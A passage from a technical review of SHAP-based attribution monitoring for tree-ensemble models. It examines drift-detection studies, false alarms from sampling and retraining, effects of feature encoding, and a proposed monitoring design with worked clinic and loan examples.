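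The synthetic data had 25,000 rows and 20 features. The random forest lost a tenth of its AUC points while its top five features kept their ranks, so a team monitoring only those five would have missed the drop. The result for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, on household spending is a second clear miss. But on the synthetic data, XGBoost's top five did change, and the random forest's top ten changed slightly.

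The study also tests one natural shift by applying models trained on 2017–2019 household spending to data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The random forest's AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.845, and its top five features stayed the same. XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.829, and one of its top five features changed.

A further test used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants for predicting who will reoffend. The researchers added noise to age and race, and measured how often a random forest wrongly predicted reoffending among people who did not reoffend:

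| Group | No noise | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 37.84% | 44.50% | 70.39% |
| Privileged group | 10.17% | 13.23% | 36.17% |

The gap between the groups widened from 27.7 to 34.2 points under strong noise. The rate rose substantially for both groups, but proportionally more for the privileged group, where it more than tripled. Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the noise, so monitoring the top five did not reveal the widening gap.

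Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group. False alarms rose far more than that, so the model must also have correctly flagged more people who did reoffend, unless nearly everyone in the group reoffended. It was therefore predicting that many more people would reoffend. Counting those predictions, which doesn't require knowing who reoffended, would probably have revealed the change. Since scores can't drift more than attributions, comparing the complete attributions should have been able to reveal it too.

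Zafar and colleagues explain the stable rankings differently, writing that TreeSHAP perturbs the data around a row and fits a simple model to the results. That describes LIME, another explanation method. The rankings more likely stayed stable because the study compares only the order of the features' mean absolute SHAP values. Noise added to many features at once may raise or lower several of these means together without changing their order.

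The researchers' preferred alternative is a surrogate, a single decision tree trained to imitate the ensemble. The surrogate's important features changed in most tests, but the researchers retrained it on the noisy data each time. Some of the change may come from the retraining, because small differences in the data can make a tree choose different splits. The important features also changed when the model had not got worse. With Gaussian noise on household spending, the random forest's AUC went from 0.8700 to 0.8699, yet the old and new surrogates shared only two of their top five features.

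The full system raises an alert if any of its signals crosses a threshold, and it raised one in all 22 combinations of data, noise and model. All 22 used shifted data, so the study did not measure how often the system raises an alert when nothing has changed. The researchers acknowledge that they focused on detecting drift and may have increased false alarms. The experiments are good evidence that a model can lose much of its accuracy while its top-five ranking stays stable, but weak evidence that the proposed system is better.

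### A stable ranking in a changing loan market

Such rankings can be very stable on real data. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained an XGBoost model with 18 features to predict defaults on LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2016, then applied it to loans from 2017 and 2018. The rankings by mean absolute SHAP value in those two years had a correlation of 0.9959, equivalent to two pairs of neighbouring features swapping places.

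Meanwhile, the distribution of credit utilisation (the share of available credit that a borrower uses) moved away from the training data. Its stability index rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.2 indicate drift. The index for the interest rate, the most important feature, rose from 0.07 to 0.15.

These figures show that a ranking can stay almost the same while an input drifts, although they use different baselines. The stability index compares each year with the training years, while the correlation compares 2017 with 2018. The model's AUC was 0.709 in 2017 and 0.711 in 2018, so the figures don't show that the ranking missed a failure. Credit utilisation was not among the five most important features, so its drift may have had little effect on the predictions.

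One measure of performance, precision, did fall. Of the borrowers the model predicted would default, 35.4% did so in 2017 and 26.0% in 2018. The share of all loans in the data that ended in default also fell, from 23.1% to 15.8%. This lower default rate accounts for the whole fall in precision. If the model had flagged the same proportions of defaulters and non-defaulters as in 2017, the lower rate alone would have reduced precision to 25.4%.

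Even that change in the default rate is uncertain, because the data include only loans that borrowers had repaid or the lender had written off, and many of the 2018 loans were probably still running when the dataset ended. A bank that compared only the two SHAP rankings would have had no warning that its default predictions were now wrong more often.

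## Alarms that do not mean the model is worse

Attribution monitoring also raises alarms about models that predict as well as before. The cause can be chance, a harmless change in the data, a retrained model or a change in how the team computes the attributions.

### Sampling noise and repeated tests

A test at the 1% level raises a false alarm 1% of the time when nothing has changed. A team that tests the attributions of 100 independent features every day gets at least one false alarm on 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.01%, which keeps false alarms to at most 1% of days even if the features are correlated. However, a feature's average attribution then has to move 3.9 standard errors to raise an alarm, instead of 2.6, so detecting the same change takes roughly twice as many rows.

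Fixed thresholds have a different weakness, because they ignore batch size. In a batch of *n* rows from an unchanged population, the population stability index averages about (*B* − 1)/*n* by chance, where *B* is the number of bins. With ten bins, the average is 0.18 for 50 rows, just below the usual threshold of 0.2, and 0.02 for 500 rows.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured the effect in a paper for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Singh drew a batch from a census dataset with 14 features on each of 30 simulated days and compared it with a fixed reference set. Since the distribution never changed, every alarm was false. In a separate test, Singh gradually shifted the age column by up to 20 years and counted the days on which each detector noticed. The false alarms are averages over five runs:

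| Detector | False-alarm days, 50 rows | False-alarm days, 100 rows | False-alarm days, 200 rows | Drift days detected, 200 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Classifier separating old from new rows | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 46% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD (compares all columns jointly) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| MMD (compares all columns jointly) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

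The stability index raised an alarm every day with 50 rows and never with 300 or more. The low counts for the statistical tests are harder to interpret. One test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on 1.5 days out of 30, and 14 independent tests should do so on about 15, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test never averaged more than 0.4. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, yet the counts are identical with and without it, so the software may have applied a correction both times. The study is therefore good evidence about the stability index but not about uncorrected tests. It also monitors inputs rather than attributions.

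Very large batches cause the opposite problem. Fever's SHAP value in the clinic has a standard deviation of 21.5 points, so with a million patients, a shift of 0.1 points in its average is more than four standard errors. This shift is highly statistically significant but too small to matter, so an alarm should also require a minimum size of change.

### Harmless changes in the data

A monitor can detect a real change that doesn't affect accuracy, as in the clinic's flu season.

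Some teams look for features that have drifted and are also important to the model. This shortcut can raise a false alarm even when the attributions don't change. Suppose the clinic's new thermometers read 0.5°C too high above 39°C. The distribution of an important feature has changed, but every patient stays on the same side of the 38°C split, so the scores and SHAP values stay the same.

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, by Decker and colleagues, compares both kinds of signal with XPE, the method described earlier that estimates harm by matching new rows to old ones and dividing the expected change in error among the features. XPE picks the pairs that make the total change between paired rows as small as possible, and gives each new row its old partner's outcome. If the outcome probabilities differ by at most ε within each pair, and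 errors lie between 0 and 1, the estimated error is wrong by at most 2ε.

The researchers added simulated camera faults, such as fog and speckles, to four image datasets. They then restored parts of each image and measured how far the error fell. XPE's values correlated with this fall at between 0.25 and 0.82, depending on the dataset and fault. For changes in ordinary attributions, the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.32 and was usually close to zero.

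The results for boosted trees are much weaker. On four tabular datasets, Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's average and measured the change in XGBoost's error on each row. Differences in attributions had a correlation with this change of between −0.07 and 0.06, and XPE had one of between 0.03 and 0.12. A variant based on the model's uncertainty reached 0.31 on one dataset. These tests compare single rows, so they don't rule out a stronger link between attribution drift and error over a whole month. But they give no reason to use a change in attributions as a measure of how much the model's error has grown.

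XPE can also raise a false alarm. In flu season, 20 more of every 100 patients have both symptoms. XPE has to pair these 20 with earlier patients whose outcome was 0. The model gives these 20 a score of 80, so XPE estimates a mean squared error of 0.2 × 6,400 = 1,280, although the true error is 0. XPE is better suited to faults that alter individual rows, such as a broken sensor, than to changes in the mix of patients.

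### Retraining

A team that retrains its model every month compares attributions from different models. When two columns carry nearly the same information, the trees can split on either one, and the choice may depend on a random seed. With path-dependent TreeSHAP, just reversing the order of the clinic's splits changes the values from 36 and 12 to 12 and 36.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that once the first tree has split on one of two correlated features, even if the choice was arbitrary, the leftover errors make later trees slightly more likely to split on the same feature. They repeated training 50 times on simulated data with ten groups of five features, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. The importance rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.958 for a single tuned model, 0.938 for one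 model with about 15,000 trees, and 0.977 for the averaged SHAP values of several independently trained models.

The problem is common in real data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (*The Attribution Impossibility*, 2026) trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in the importance ranking in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among larger ones. Pairs anywhere in the ranking counted, although the paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the most important feature.

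Random seeds are only one source of this variation. On a breast cancer dataset with 435 pairs of features, 50 models trained on the same rows with different seeds produced 67 unstable pairs. Fixing the seed and giving each model a different 80% of the rows produced 45. When the models trained on the same rows without subsampling rows or columns, all 50 gave identical rankings. The number of datasets with unstable pairs also varied with the hyperparameters. Of eight datasets, five had unstable pairs with 50 trees of depth four, four with 100 trees of depth eight, and six with 200 trees of depth two and a higher learning rate.

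Correlation between two features does not by itself make their importance ranking unstable. Two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed order in 48% of cases, while a pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance changed order in only 2%. On a dataset of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable ranking.

The top of a SHAP feature ranking is usually steadier than the rest. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares global SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of random seeds. The full rankings of the tree ensembles had an average correlation of only 0.76 to 0.79, because many features with importances near zero swapped places. For boosted trees, the overlap between the top five features averaged 0.80, where 1 means the same five and 0.67 means one differs. Comparing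 only the leading features therefore avoids many alarms about features that hardly matter.

Averaging the attributions of several independently trained models also helps, but it takes many models to settle the order of a close pair. For the two tumour measurements, the order changed in 45% of cases with averages of ten models and 30% with averages of 25. It never changed with averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there was no second average to compare. Adding up the attributions of correlated features for each patient takes less computation, and it removes any change that only moves credit between those features.

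### Separating new data from a new model

To find out whether the data or the retraining caused a change, a team can compute attributions for both models on both sets of data. Take the earlier case in which the clinic's retrained model splits on the duplicate "feels hot" column instead of fever. With interventional attributions and the 100 training patients as reference data, the global importances are:

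| Model | Feature | Old patients | Flu-season patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Fever | 20 | 21.6 |
| Old | Feels hot | 0 | 0 |
| New | Fever | 0 | 0 |
| New | Feels hot | 20 | 21.6 |

A dashboard that compares last year's model and patients with this year's shows fever's attribution falling from 20 to 0. Scoring the flu-season patients with the old model shows that the change in patients accounts for a rise of only 1.6. Scoring the old patients with the new model shows that retraining moved the credit from fever to the other column. The two columns' combined attribution rises from 20 to 21.6, and the flu season accounts for all of that increase. The clinic can also check whether the two models agree on the same patients and, once it has outcomes, compare their errors.

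Caraker and colleagues used a similar crossed design, combining seven samples of simulated data with seven model seeds. For a single tuned model, they attributed 41% of the variation in importance to the choice of model, 38% to the data sample and the rest to their interaction and noise. With averaged attributions, the choice of model accounted for only 16%.

Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, compares a fixed model with a retrained one over time. The data are synthetic card transactions from 2019 and 2020. Wu trained one XGBoost model on the first three months and used it to explain each of the next 21. Another design retrained the model every month on all the data so far. Each month, Wu calculated global importance from path-dependent TreeSHAP, using up to 2,000 transactions, and scaled the values to add up to 1. The table gives the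 average Jensen–Shannon distance between consecutive months, and the lowest rank correlation with the first month:

| Transactions | Distance, fixed model | Distance, retrained | Lowest correlation, fixed model | Lowest correlation, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Fraudulent | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

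Retraining tripled the measured drift for all transactions. Some of this increase may come from path-dependent TreeSHAP, because each retraining changes the cover and the order of the splits. Wu measured only the attributions, so the audit doesn't show whether months with more drift also had more errors.

Wu concludes that explanations of fraud cases move much more than those of ordinary traffic, which a single global plot would hide. Sampling noise probably explains part of the gap. As the monthly sample grew from 1,000 to 2,000 and 5,000, the distance for all transactions fell from 0.017 to 0.012 and then 0.009. Pure noise would shrink at about this rate, in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The fraud samples had only 258 to 592 cases a month. If the same scaling holds for samples that small, noise would produce a distance of about 0.02 to 0.03, roughly half of the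 0.057 measured for fraud. Comparing the fraud cases with equally small samples of ordinary transactions would show how much of the gap is real.

### Changed reference data and encodings

Attributions can change even when the patients and the model stay the same, as when the clinic updated its reference data for the flu season. Drawing a new random sample of reference data from the same population can also cause an alarm. All patients with both symptoms have the same attribution for fever, so if a new sample changes it from 24 to 25, it changes for 40% of all patients. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is then at least 0.4, however small the change, and explaining more patients only lowers the p-value. Ensembles with hundreds of trees produce more varied attributions, which makes the jump in distance less extreme.

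Rankings can exaggerate such small differences. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses Kernel SHAP, a sampling method that works for any model, to explain the same decisions repeatedly and compares the results. Distances between the attributions almost never exceeded the study's threshold. But on a credit dataset, differences between the sets of top three features exceeded a separate threshold in 10% to 65% of comparisons.

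A feature's encoding also affects its attributions. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) tests grouping continuous features, such as age, into bins and encoding categories, such as race, in different ways. These choices could greatly change a feature's SHAP importance with little effect on the predictions. According to the paper, a vendor could use this to hide how much a model relies on a protected characteristic.

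Suppose a software update at the clinic replaces the fever column with two yes/no columns, one for mild and one for high fever. A fifth of patients with a fever have a high one, whether or not they cough. The model still gives 80 to everyone with a cough and either type of fever. For a patient with a mild fever and a cough, the interventional attributions change from 24 for fever and 24 for cough to 27.7 for mild fever, −3.5 for high fever and 23.7 for cough. The total for fever also changes slightly, to 24.3, because some hybrids combine "no high fever" from this patient with "no mild fever" from a reference patient with a high fever, and so have no fever at all. Laberge and Pequignot's method treats such columns as one feature and gives fever 24 again.

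After a change like this, the team should recompute the baseline attributions for the same old rows with the new reference data or encoding. Comparing new attributions with the stored ones would mix the change in the calculation with any change in the patients.

### A monitoring design

A team can avoid many of these alarms by saving the model, the actual reference rows, the feature encoding and the attribution settings, and using them unchanged for every comparison, as Meta does with its saved model and default values. When the team deploys a new model, it can run the four-way comparison before starting a new baseline.

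The team can add up the attributions of correlated features for each row and compare the distribution of each group's signed total between the baseline and the live data. This reduces false alarms because there are fewer tests. If the tests are independent, testing 20 groups daily at the 1% level gives at least one false alarm on 18% of days, compared with 63% when testing 100 features. Changes within a group can cancel out, so the team should keep the individual attributions available for diagnosis.

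The alarm threshold should depend on how many false alarms the team can investigate. One false alarm a year with weekly checks means a rate of about 2% per check. To set the threshold, the team can split a stable past period into batches the size of the live ones, compare each with the baseline, and record each batch's largest distance across all the groups. The threshold is the 98th percentile of these distances, which accounts for the number of tests, the correlation between them and the batch size. Using real past weeks also includes ordinary seasonal variation, which random samples leave out, but a year of data has only about one week beyond the 98th percentile, so the estimate is rough.

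In the clinic, the average SHAP value of fever across each week's 100 patients has a standard error of 2.15 points. An alarm that goes off when this average shifts by more than 5 points in either direction would go off falsely about once a year. During flu season, the average shifts by 8 points, which would set off the alarm in about nine weeks out of ten even though the model is still accurate.

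An attribution alarm should therefore prompt an investigation before any retraining. The team needs to check the inputs, the scores, the record of software and data changes and, above all, the errors on cases with known outcomes. *DriftGuard*, the supply-chain framework, similarly combines four detectors, for a rise in forecast errors, changes in the inputs, unusual patterns in the errors and a sustained shift in the running total of errors. It raises an alarm only when at least three detectors are triggered, so a change in the inputs alone can't cause one.

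In tests on Walmart sales with artificial drift in 20% of the products, the combination detected 97.8% of the drifts after an average of 4.2 days, with a false positive rate of 3.2%. The error detector alone found 92% and took 12 days. The artificial drifts were large, such as a 20% fall in demand. A shop also knows its sales every day, while a lender that waits years for outcomes would have to rely on a small labelled sample or partial outcomes.

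Researchers have tested parts of this design separately, including averaging over models, fixed baselines and voting among detectors. It appears that no one has published a trial of the grouped attribution test, with a threshold set from past batches, on boosted trees in continuous use. The closest evidence is Meta's attempt to raise alarms continuously from feature importance, and those alarms had low precision.
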